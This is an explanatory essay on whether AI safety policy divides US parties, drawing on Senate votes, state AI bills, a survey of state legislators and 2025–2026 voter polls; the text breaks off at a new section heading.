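# Whether AI safety is a partisan issue in democratic politics

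## What makes an issue partisan, and what counts as AI safety policy

AI safety policy is law or government action meant to reduce severe harm from the most capable AI systems. Examples include requirements to test models before release and report dangerous incidents, outside audits and, most restrictively, limits on what companies may develop. Most proposals target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Many are motivated by the prospect of transformative AI, which would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

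An issue is partisan if someone's party is a good predictor of their position on it. In the United States, abortion is partisan and daylight saving time is not. Where AI safety falls between those two matters to voters who think transformative AI may arrive within a term or two, because they need to know whether a candidate's party predicts their position on it. It also matters to advocates deciding whom to talk to. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. Donald Trump, a Republican president, will face Democratic majorities in both chambers of Congress there from January 2027.

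### Voters, legislators and leaders

A party includes at least voters, legislators and leaders, and these groups may disagree about an issue. Polls measure voters' opinions, and roll-call votes record each legislator's choice by name. Leaders, such as presidents and the heads of parliamentary parties, make speeches, sign or refuse bills, and press their legislators on how to vote. People who call an issue partisan often have evidence about only one of these groups.

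A Utah bill shows that politicians in the same party can disagree about AI policy. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, wrote HB 286, which would have made developers of the largest models publish safety plans and report incidents to the state. A House committee passed it without dissent. In February 2026, the Republican White House wrote to the Utah Senate's Republican majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia beat a sitting Republican state senator in a June primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5. The result shows that a Republican could oppose the White House on AI and still win his party's voters, though primaries depend on many things and the margin is not evidence that voters had AI in mind.

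Republican leaders and Republican legislators had split in a similar way in Washington a year earlier. In July 2025 the White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported a state-law moratorium, a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from Trump's tax bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

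The disagreement can also stay hidden because party leaders can pressure their legislators to vote together. Canen and Kendall, who modelled votes in Congress between 1927 and 2018, estimate that party discipline accounted for around 65 per cent of the polarisation in roll-call voting in 2018. The exact figure depends on their model, but if it is roughly right, a party-line vote on an AI bill would be weak evidence that the members themselves held opposite views about AI.

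### Bipartisan, nonpartisan and cross-cutting

The terms "bipartisan", "nonpartisan" and "cross-cutting" describe different situations, though people use them almost interchangeably for any issue that is not partisan. On a bipartisan issue, both parties support the same position. On a nonpartisan issue, the parties take no side, sometimes because nobody has yet given them a reason to. A cross-cutting issue divides each party internally more than it divides the parties from each other.

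Whether AI safety is bipartisan, cross-cutting or nonpartisan affects how voters can choose between candidates on the issue. If it is bipartisan, the party label is uninformative, but this matters little because either candidate will do. If it is cross-cutting, the label is just as uninformative, but the candidates may differ enormously, so voters have to look at each one's record. If it is nonpartisan, the candidates may have no record to look at.

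The party gap puts a number on the difference between parties:

party gap = | share of party A in favour − share of party B in favour |

The result is in percentage points, and the bars mean the sign is ignored. Scholars of legislatures have used the same measure for nearly a century. *On Measuring Partisanship in Roll Call Voting* (Cox and Poole, 2002) calls it the Rice index of party dissimilarity, after Rice's 1928 work.

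The US Senate produced both extremes within a quarter of an hour on 1 July 2025, during an all-night session on a budget bill. It then had 53 Republicans, 45 Democrats and 2 independents who sit with the Democrats, as the Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025) records, so the Democratic side numbered 47. At 4:37 in the morning the Senate rejected an amendment on wind and solar power by 47 to 53, a vote that the floor log of the Senate Press Gallery (2025) lists as "Party line". Everyone on the Democratic side was in favour and no Republican was:

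| 47/47 − 0/53 | = | 100% − 0% | = 100 points

Thirteen minutes earlier the same senators had voted 99 to 1 to strike the state-law moratorium from the bill. The lone no came from Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a Republican, so 52 of the 53 Republicans were in favour:

| 47/47 − 52/53 | = | 100% − 98.1% | = 1.9 points

Leaving out the two independents changes neither result.

Many votes fall in between. Earlier that night, 21 Republicans supported an amendment to end tax credits for wind and solar power, while 32 Republicans and the whole Democratic side opposed it. The gap was 39.6 percentage points, even though a majority of each party voted no. Voteview's *Party Unity Scores* use a common yes-or-no test and exclude this vote, because they count only votes in which a majority of one party opposes a majority of the other.

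A 2-point gap can mean a bipartisan issue, with 98 and 96 per cent of the two parties in favour, or a cross-cutting one, with 51 and 49 per cent in favour. Reports of the gap therefore need to include both shares and the name of the party that is more in favour, which the formula omits. A large gap also doesn't show what caused it. Cox and Poole note that such measures rise when parties try harder to influence their members, and also when the members of a party simply come to think more alike.

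The partisan gap also depends heavily on the question. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. Asked to choose between two statements, 76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans picked the one describing AI's social and ethical risks as a major concern, a gap of 6 points. Asked what kind of oversight they preferred, 67 per cent of Democrats and 38 per cent of Republicans chose formal government regulation, a gap of 29 points. Only about 2 per cent of invited legislators responded, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the same legislators were much more divided by party over how to oversee AI than over whether its risks were a major concern.

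### Why 99 to 1 was not agreement on policy

The senators who struck the moratorium were voting on whether to remove one section from a budget bill, not on whether a company must test a model. They had quite different reasons for their votes.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the moratorium, voted to strike it. Just before the vote, he had withdrawn a five-year compromise that, by his account in the Congressional Record (2025), would have passed easily a few hours earlier. He suggested a voice vote, which records no names, since many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". Because the moratorium's supporters had already given up, the vote count is a poor measure of how many there were.

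Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who moved the winning amendment to strike the AI regulation moratorium, argued that states were protecting children and artists while Congress passed nothing. She objected to blocking the states before Congress had passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy, but not to federal override as such, according to a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that some Republicans worried about internet grants that the moratorium put at risk. Maria Cantwell, the Democratic co-sponsor, spoke of state consumer protection laws and a national framework still to come. The single no vote, from Tillis, is also hard to interpret because he voted against the entire budget bill at noon the same day.

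Eleven months later, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Senate vote was therefore not a settled bipartisan rejection of overriding state laws. Jacobson and colleagues use "pseudo-consensus" for agreement on mild measures that may not last once legislators consider more detailed regulation, and their warning applies at least as well to agreement on removing a clause.

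### The boundary of AI safety policy

The moratorium would have reached nearly every kind of state AI law. States enacted 131 AI laws in 2025 alone, according to a technology trade group's count reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most laws about AI are not AI safety policy in the sense used here. One clear example of AI safety policy, also covered in that article, is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026. It covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it would limit new state requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Another is a Senate draft that would let the federal government block the release of unsafe models, described in Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

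Other issues involve AI but have little else in common with this core. Arguments over data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, are mostly about electricity bills, water and land. Someone worried about severe harm could support a ban on building them because it might slow AI development, but most of the dispute would exist even if AI were perfectly safe. Job losses call for remedies such as retraining or income support. Child safety and deepfakes (faked images, audio or video of real people) involve harms that ordinary, widely available systems already cause. Complaints about political bias in chatbots concern which opinions their answers favour.

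The line between AI safety policy and other policy is not perfectly sharp. Utah's HB 286 combined safety plans for the largest models with child protection plans for popular chatbots. Controls on exporting advanced chips to China count as AI safety policy if their purpose is to limit who can build dangerous systems, and as ordinary security policy if their purpose is to hold back a rival's military. Many supporters want both. Still, practitioners draw the distinction themselves. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia would leave children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

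The distinction matters because party politics differ across these issues, and a party or a single politician can lead on one and resist action on another. Jacobson and colleagues did four case studies of enacted state AI laws, none of them about frontier models. Idaho's legislature, which has a large Republican majority, voted unanimously to open up the software that assesses defendants before trial. Colorado's law on AI in insurance pricing, where the debate centred on racial discrimination, passed on a party-line vote with Republicans opposed. In the Senate, Blackburn, a Republican, led the defence of state laws protecting children and artists. In the same debate Cruz, also a Republican, accused the moratorium's opponents of wanting to "mandate woke AI".

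Mixing the issues leads to bad inferences. In September 2026 Senate Democrats blocked a Republican-led bill on the energy costs of data centres, arguing that it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* (2026). That was in a sense a partisan fight about AI, but it is no evidence of which party would require safety tests. Poll questions can also mix the issues. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll that November said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The result bears on salience, which is how much an issue weighs in a vote, and not on what voters think about the issue. A voter angry about an electricity bill and one afraid of losing control of AI would both have said yes.

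### American rules that shape the outcome

In a primary, a party's voters choose its candidate for the general election. Where one party nearly always wins the seat, the primary effectively decides who holds it, and an incumbent has more to fear from a rival in the same party than from the opposition. Party labels don't help primary voters choose, since all the candidates share the same one.

Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so 41 can stop a bill that a majority supports. A Democratic minority could block the data centre bill this way. The main exception is budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets certain budget bills pass by simple majority. The Senate struck the moratorium from one of these bills, which then passed 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie. If the moratorium had stayed in the bill, it could have become law without any Democratic votes.

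Whatever voters think, a federal AI safety law will need some Republican support to pass before 2029. The president can veto a bill, and Congress can override the veto only with two thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 House members if everyone votes. Lau and colleagues gave the Democrats 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats after the November 2026 elections. With those numbers, Democrats would need 4 Republican senators to end debate on an AI safety bill, and 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans to override a veto by Trump.

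Preemption is when a federal rule overrides state laws or forbids states from making them. A ceiling stops states from going further than the federal rule, while a floor lets stricter state laws stand. Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act to a floor in November 2026. Savings clauses list the kinds of state law that survive, such as protections for minors. Who may preempt state laws is disputed. Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the privacy lawyer Alan Butler argues that a president has no authority to eliminate them (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

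Whether to regulate frontier models and whether to override state laws are separate questions, but Congress keeps putting them in one bill. The Senate draft that Stan describes would give the federal government the power to block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws. A senator might support one provision and oppose the other, and a single vote on the package would not show which.

Money enters largely through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Federal law limits how much a donor can give directly to a candidate, but not to a super PAC. A super PAC can support Republicans in one district and Democrats in another, so its spending need not follow party lines.

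## How a new issue becomes attached to one party

When an issue is new, most legislators have no firm opinion about it and no instructions from their party. They first hear about it from people lobbying for or against a law, who describe the problem in whatever way helps their case. Then a president or another party leader takes a position, which acts as a party cue, telling supporters which side is theirs. Businesses and campaign groups turn to the party more likely to protect their interests. After that, a legislator who breaks with the party can lose donors, allies and a primary, so positions harden, as they did on climate change.

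These steps can overlap or come in a different order, and some issues never complete them. AI is useful for studying the early steps because states were passing AI laws before party leaders had said much about the subject. Jacobson and colleagues examined that period, 2019 to 2022, using their survey of state legislators and records of hearings and votes on enacted laws. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so their evidence dates from before most voters had used a chatbot.

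### The four triggers

Jacobson and colleagues name four features of a proposal that can set off a party fight, which they call partisan triggers. One is the problem definition, meaning what people say has gone wrong. Legislators have a party line to fall back on when they hear that software discriminates by race, but not when they hear that nobody can see how it reaches its decisions. Another trigger is the policy tool, meaning what the government would do about the problem. Requiring companies to tell people that they use AI revives few old arguments, but setting up an agency with inspectors revives the one about how big government should be.

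Stakeholders are a trigger for partisanship because legislators judge a bill partly by who supports it. A Republican may discount a civil rights group and a Democrat may discount a trade association, but both might listen to a computer scientist. The remaining trigger is the policy field a bill falls under, such as criminal justice or insurance. Each field has its own committees, lobbyists and long-standing disputes, and a new issue placed there tends to inherit them.

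AI fits into many policy fields, so advocates have some choice about where to place a proposal. Jacobson and colleagues call a policy field a "subsystem", and they call the search for the field where a proposal will meet the least resistance "subsystem shopping". Political scientists already had the idea of venue shopping, which means choosing the institution that will decide, such as a court instead of a legislature. A subsystem shopper can keep a bill in the same legislature and present it as a rule about schools instead of policing.

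Whether advocates frame AI as an ethical or an economic issue seems to have little effect on whether legislators pay attention. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports a field experiment in which state legislators engaged no more with an ethical framing than with an economic one. Stories about AI raised engagement by 34 per cent and expert information by 28 per cent, compared with a control group. The experiment measured engagement rather than support, so the framing may still affect which side a legislator takes. Legislators also engaged more in states with less previous experience of AI policy, which fits the idea that they are most open to persuasion early on.

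### What state legislators thought in 2021

Jacobson and colleagues sent their survey to 7,355 state legislators, and the 129 responses came from 44 states. Of those who responded, 65 per cent said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no statistically significant difference between the parties. Almost everyone, 96 per cent, wanted AI to be carefully managed. On other questions the party gap ranged from 3 points to 36:

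| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks of self-driving cars outweigh benefits | 28% | 31% | 3 |
| Risks of personalised recommendations outweigh benefits | 53% | 48% | 5 |
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | 6 |
| Would support a data privacy law | 70% | 61% | 9 |
| Risks of automating labour outweigh benefits | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| Government should formally regulate AI | 67% | 38% | 29 |
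| Risks of police use outweigh benefits | 51% | 18% | 33 |
| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh benefits | 65% | 29% | 36 |

Republicans were also about 31 points less likely than Democrats to support increasing the government's capacity and expertise in AI. So the parties were far apart on policing, weapons and giving government more power, issues that had divided them long before AI.

The parties disagreed somewhat less than the 29-point gap on formal regulation suggests. Legislators could also choose government monitoring and incentives without formal regulation, and 53 per cent of Republicans did. In total, about 91 per cent of Republicans and all of the Democrats chose one of these two forms of government oversight. Only 8 per cent of Republicans wanted to leave companies to regulate themselves.

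The small gaps between the parties are less certain than the large ones. With only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans in the sample, a gap has to reach roughly 18 points to be statistically significant. The parties could therefore differ by 10 points on whether to start regulating now, even though the survey found no significant difference. Legislators interested in AI may also have been more likely to answer, and none from California or Texas took part.

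Surveys of 524 local elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023 found that party already predicted support for regulating AI, with Democrats more in favour. This finding and the one from state legislators can both be true, because the legislators were close on whether AI needed attention but far apart on what government should do, and a question about support for regulation is mostly about what government should do. Sample size probably matters too, since a survey of about 500 people can detect a gap of about 10 points that the state survey would usually miss. The parties are also close on concern among the wider public, where Pew Research Center (2025) found that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

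Jacobson and colleagues also used principal component analysis, a statistical technique, to find the main dimensions along which legislators' answers differed. The largest explained 54 per cent of the variation and ran from enthusiasm for innovation to concern about ethics and support for regulation. Party had little to do with where legislators fell on it, but mattered on a second dimension, which explained 21 per cent. In late 2021, AI therefore looked more like a cross-cutting issue than a partisan one, at least among the 91 legislators who answered every question in the analysis.

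### From a unanimous vote to a party-line one

Jacobson and colleagues also followed five bills in three states from committee to final vote, which makes it possible to compare what legislators did with what they told researchers.

As introduced, a 2019 Idaho bill required proof that software used to assess defendants before trial was free of bias. Supporters told a House committee that such software let racial bias into the courts. Opponents denied this, and a representative of the state's defence lawyers argued that cash bail was the real injustice and the bill was a "solution in search of a problem". The Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then argued instead that the main problem was that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. The bill narrowly left committee, and Chaney agreed to amend it. The amended version dropped the requirement to prove the absence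 of bias and kept only a duty to open the tools to public inspection. The legislature passed it unanimously.

Chaney had unlikely help from the American Bail Coalition, which represents bail insurance companies and was central to drafting the bill. Its members make money when defendants have to post bail, so software that helped courts release people without it threatened their business. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The testimony interested legislators who had opposed the bill and shifted the debate from crime to the state's use of software in general.

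The Illinois legislature took up the use of AI in hiring twice. A 2019 bill required employers to tell job applicants if AI would analyse their video interviews, and to get their consent. The House committee did not debate it, a Republican member called it a good personal protection measure on the floor, and it passed with support from both parties. In 2021 an amendment required employers who relied on AI alone to choose whom to interview in person to report to the state the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires. The amendment had no enforcement provisions, and Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended it as "dipping our toe in the water", but a small bloc of Republicans in each chamber voted against it. Some legislators objected to the burden on small businesses.

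Colorado's 2021 bill on insurance pricing required insurers to test their systems for discrimination and report the results. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents testified against it or asked for major changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified in favour. No academics testified. Legislators argued about how much racial discrimination there was in insurance and whether the market or the government should deal with it, and they voted along party lines.

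A year later the Colorado legislature restricted the use of facial recognition by police and public schools, including a pause on new purchases. The bill was tougher than the insurance law, but it split the Republicans instead of uniting them against it, and some of the loudest critics of the insurance bill voted for it. Six academics gave evidence, all in favour. The only two witnesses who opposed the bill came from an industry association and Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. The police were not united against the restrictions, and a representative of the state's police chiefs wanted a pause until there were proper rules.

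The two Colorado bills are the study's most informative comparison because largely the same people voted on both, a year apart. The stricter bill got more Republican votes, so the policy tool can't explain the difference. The prominence of race in each debate fits the votes much better. Race dominated the insurance debate, was one concern among several in the facial recognition debate, and had dropped out of the Idaho bill before the unanimous vote. It also entered the Illinois debate at the point where some Republicans left. Virginia Tech's *How certain media talks about artificial intelligence may have everything to do* (2023) describes a similar effect in the press, where coverage of AI became more negative after the murder of George Floyd in 2020 drew attention to social bias.

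Organised business opposition fits almost as well, though. Insurers fought the Colorado insurance bill together, while the makers of facial recognition software had few allies. Another possible explanation, separate from the four triggers, is whom each law restricted. The Idaho and facial recognition laws mainly restricted government use of AI, and many Republicans like restricting government, whereas the insurance law restricted companies. Five bills are too few to tell these explanations apart, and since Jacobson and colleagues chose only enacted laws, they could not observe bills that failed because of partisan conflict.

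### Party cues

In most of these debates, no national leader had told legislators or voters which side to take, but that has changed. Jacobson and colleagues point to the 2025 AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

Experiments on other issues suggest that party cues can change opinion. Ma and Miles (2025) described a hypothetical trade agreement to Americans and randomly varied which party supported it. Support fell significantly when people learned that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party backed it. If opinion on AI works the same way, a president who embraces a safety law could reduce support for it among the opposing party's voters, even if they liked the policy beforehand.

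Party cues are probably weaker outside experiments. In *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, Skytte (2025) tested cues as they appear in real news coverage, which usually says more about the policy itself, and found that most people barely changed their views. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* also found, in three survey experiments, that people followed their party significantly less when they learned that it had taken its position because of lobbyists or campaign donors. This could matter a good deal for AI, because the companies that regulation would affect are also large political donors.

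One experiment shows how easily party loyalty can affect people's responses to AI products. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT. A short message telling people that the chatbot was biased against their party reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28 per cent. But people who distrust a chatbot could as easily favour regulating its maker as oppose it.

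*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) tested whether a candidate's position on AI affects support for the candidate. Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which has publicly opposed preemption, and gave each person one randomly chosen combination of a candidate's party and AI policy. Proposing to make AI companies liable for harm to children helped candidates of both parties, including with their own party's core voters. As Toscano and Stone acknowledge, people are poor at predicting what would change their vote. Child safety is also an easier cause to support than safety testing. Still, the result suggests that voters in early 2026 did not see holding AI companies liable as a position held only by the other party.

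None of these experiments tested whether people change their minds about an AI safety rule after learning where party leaders stand on it. The trend in opinion of AI companies suggests that they might, but doesn't establish it. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in the Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations, Republicans and Democrats viewed the companies about equally in 2024. By May 2026, with a Republican administration promoting AI, Republicans had grown more favourable and Democrats' favourable view had almost disappeared. Party cues could explain that pattern, but so could Democrats' growing worries about jobs or electricity bills.

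### Issue ownership

A party owns an issue when voters associate the issue with that party and trust the party more than its rivals to handle it. Ownership is separate from agreement on policy, so voters of both parties might want the same safety tests but disagree about which party would deliver them.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports an early 2026 survey in which 1,330 adult citizens compared Trump with Kamala Harris, his Democratic opponent in 2024, on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans said that Harris would have done a better job. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, though the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were only 10 or 11 points wider. AI regulation was also the issue on which the most people thought the two would have done about the same, at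 24 per cent overall and 22 per cent in each party.

The Annenberg researchers take their survey results as a sign that party lines on AI are not yet settled, and the high rate of "about the same" answers supports that reading. But the 65-point partisan gap also shows how little people need to know about an issue to prefer their own side on it. Many respondents were probably just saying whether they liked Trump. Better evidence that a party owns the issue would be people trusting it more on AI than their general loyalties would predict, and the answers give little sign of that for either party.

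Politicians already have plenty of material they could use to claim AI as their party's issue. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes a study in which people's beliefs about who will gain and lose from AI already correlate with their party preferences. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator who sits with the Democrats, has released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, cites his campaign as a sign that parties are starting to give AI and work very different political meanings. If the debate about AI comes to focus mainly on jobs, parties could divide over safety rules as they already do over protecting workers, even though testing AI for dangerous capabilities does not protect jobs.

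### What the triggers predict for AI safety

AI safety starts with an advantage because its central worries, such as people losing control of AI systems or using them to make biological weapons, are new problems that no party obviously owns. They resemble the "black box" complaint that united Idaho's legislature more than the discrimination complaint that divided Colorado's. A bill that required developers to test for both catastrophic risks and racial bias would lose much of this advantage. A bill that covered military systems might lose it too, given the 36-point gap on autonomous weapons.

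Of the usual demands, requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents should divide the parties least. They give the public information without making companies get permission, much like the laws that passed easily in Idaho and Illinois in 2019. In the 2021 survey, 45 per cent of legislators supported requiring companies to assess the risks of some AI products, again with no significant party difference. However, the Colorado insurance law also required little more than testing and reporting, so light requirements evidently don't prevent a partisan fight if the affected industry is united and the problem is already associated with one party.

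Republican support for outside audits is harder to predict. Republican legislators might accept private auditors whom the government only oversees, since most preferred oversight to formal regulation. Government auditors would require expertise within government, which Republicans were much less willing to build.

The same objection applies more strongly to mandatory government review before a model's release, which combines formal regulation with a larger role for the state. Based on the triggers, we would expect a wide gap between the parties here, at least among legislators. Voters seem less divided. The Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports a 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 76 per cent of Democrats and 64 per cent of Republicans supported a formal review process for the most advanced models. This may be partly because a short poll question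 leaves out the new agency, its budget and the companies' objections, which would all come up in a legislature.

Limits on AI development will probably be the most divisive demand, since they are the strongest tool and would restrict private companies, whose views Republican legislators valued far more than Democrats did. Limits agreed through an international body would add to the conflict, because Democrats were much more willing than Republicans to listen to such bodies. The pause in Colorado's facial recognition law shows that some Republicans will vote for a halt when scientists support it and industry is divided. But that halt applied to police and schools, and stopping a company from training a model is a much bigger step for a party that generally trusts business.

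Industry's position has probably changed most since 2022. Jacobson and colleagues found that AI developers were poorly organised in the state debates and expected them to improve, and they report that lobbying has since become more coordinated. Developers who oppose a safety bill together could do what Colorado's insurers did. Established industries that AI threatens could instead persuade Republicans to support regulation, as Idaho's bail insurers did. Marsha Blackburn's defence of artists during the moratorium debate may be an example, since her state, Tennessee, has a large music industry.

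These predictions deserve only moderate confidence. Jacobson and colleagues inferred how the triggers operated from laws whose votes they already knew, and with four triggers to choose from, it is easy to explain almost any vote afterwards. Prediction is harder when the triggers point in opposite directions, as with a bill on catastrophic risk that requires only reporting but that the largest developers jointly oppose. State legislatures have voted on several such bills since 2024.

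## What voters of each party think about AI risk and regulation

Polls from 2025 and 2026 found that most Republican voters and most Democratic voters wanted safety rules for AI. The party gap on such rules was usually 12 points or less, compared with a 29-point gap between the parties' state legislators on formal regulation in 2021. But the parties have diverged on trust since 2024. Democrats now distrust both AI companies and the government that would regulate them more than Republicans do.

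### Broad agreement on safety rules

Gallup asked people in 2025 whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or to develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans chose to keep the rules. In a May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, 83 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

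Political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst found a slightly wider gap in April 2025, when 66 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans wanted the government to regulate AI strictly (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*). Party had no significant effect once they controlled for ideology, income, age and other characteristics. But ideology and party are closely linked in the United States, so controlling for ideology removes much of the information that party provides. The 12-point gap is the relevant figure for someone who knows only a voter's party.

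The most detailed poll comes from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that advocates regulation, which surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Its best-known finding is that 76 per cent of Democrats and 64 per cent of Republicans preferred "safety review" to "light-touch oversight". AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording. Under safety review, the government would examine the most advanced models before their wide release, a process that the question compared to the review of new drugs. Under light-touch oversight, it would rely mostly on companies to test their own models and step in mainly after something went wrong. A USA Today article reported the figures as plain support for review rather than as a preference between these two approaches.

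### How wording changes the gap

The AI Policy Institute put several versions of the same idea to the same people, and the party gap changed with each one:

| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap | More in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban systems more powerful than today's, rather than have no regulation | 73% | 56% | 17 | Democrats |
| Formal review like that for new drugs, rather than light-touch oversight | 76% | 64% | 12 | Democrats |
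| Required government review, rather than voluntary review | 70% | 62% | 8 | Democrats |
| Ban systems more powerful than today's, rather than require guardrails | 26% | 18% | 8 | Democrats |
| A bill in Congress requiring safety tests before release | 72% | 72% | 0 | Neither |
| A formal review that White House officials are considering | 64% | 66% | 2 | Republicans |
| Testing by government experts, already under way with AI companies | 56% | 65% | 9 | Republicans |

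The sample included roughly 350 Democrats and 340 Republicans, so a gap between them has to reach about 10 points to be statistically significant. The 12-point gap on formal review is just large enough, but most of the others are not. Someone quoting the poll could pick a question on which Democrats favor review more, one on which Republicans do, or one on which there is no difference.

Democrats' support for testing may depend on who does it. Only 56 per cent of them supported the testing that the federal government, under Trump, was already doing with companies, but 72 per cent supported a bill in Congress that would require tests. Republican support differed less between the two, at 65 and 72 per cent. The question about the White House proposal is weaker evidence, because support for it was lower than for the bill by a similar amount in both parties. The pollsters also did not vary the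 wording at random, so other differences between the questions could explain the pattern.

Support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative. Among all voters, 63 per cent chose a ban over no regulation, and 21 per cent chose the same ban over mandatory guardrails. Under the no-regulation option, users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity, and producers would face no additional rules. Few people would find that attractive, so the 63 per cent figure is poor evidence that most Americans want to stop AI development.

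Sponsorship doesn't seem to explain the high overall support for rules. Fox News and Gallup, which have no obvious interest in safety regulation, found support at least as high, as did pollsters with different politics. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025), a report for the progressive polling project Navigator Research, also found similar support for more regulation across parties.

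A sponsor's preferences show more clearly in which questions it asks and how it presents the results. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about three statements on keeping AI under human control, including one that called for a guaranteed "off switch", and gave no arguments against them. Between 82 and 88 per cent of each party agreed with them. When the institute included critics' arguments with a proposal for testing or review, support in each party was between 56 and 72 per cent.

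*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's report on the poll, calls partisan differences "negligible" and gives the widest gap as 11 points, on export controls. The institute's full results contain wider gaps, including the 17-point gap on a ban and the 12-point gap on formal review.

The report's findings on state laws can also be read another way. Half of voters would let states regulate AI until Congress passes a law, 20 per cent said that states should set their own rules, and 16 per cent would bar states from regulating it. The AI Policy Institute adds the first two groups and concludes that 70 per cent want states to keep some authority. Someone who favours preemption could add the first and last groups and conclude that 66 per cent would accept a federal takeover once Congress had acted. Both sums are correct, but the question doesn't show what the first group would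 want if Congress passed a weak law.

The party gap is wider when pollsters ask people to judge the government's record. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, 80 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Part of the gap is probably due to Republicans' reluctance to criticise a Republican administration. Even so, only 9 per cent of Republicans said the government had done too much.

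The Annenberg survey also has a better sample than the AI Policy Institute's. Annenberg used a probability-based panel, whose members are chosen at random, while the institute used web panels that people opt into. This may have affected some results. The institute found voters under 35 much less concerned about AI than those over 65. But Annenberg found people under 30 the most likely to expect AI to harm the country, and *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found the same in a Pew Research Center survey. The questions differ, so these results don't prove that the institute's sample is bad, but they are a reason to rely on its poll more for how wording changes answers than for exact percentages.

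### Agreement that leaves out the costs

"Safety testing" is easy to support because it sounds like something only a careless company would resist. None of the pollsters told respondents how long a review might delay a useful product or what would happen if a model failed its tests. Gallup came closest by mentioning slower development, and support remained strong. But Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep, and 79 per cent of the same sample said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many people evidently want both safety rules and an American lead in AI, so the poll offers little guidance to a legislator who has to choose between them.

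The partisan gap can widen when a poll question makes the trade-off plain, as two polls on international cooperation show. The AI Policy Institute asked about shared safety standards, likened them to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation, and found 55 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans in favour. Fox News asked whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently. Balara reports that about 6 in 10 Democrats chose coordination and about 6 in 10 Republicans chose independence. The gap was 6 points in the first poll and about 20 in the second, though the polls were only a month apart.

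### How Democrats became the more distrustful party

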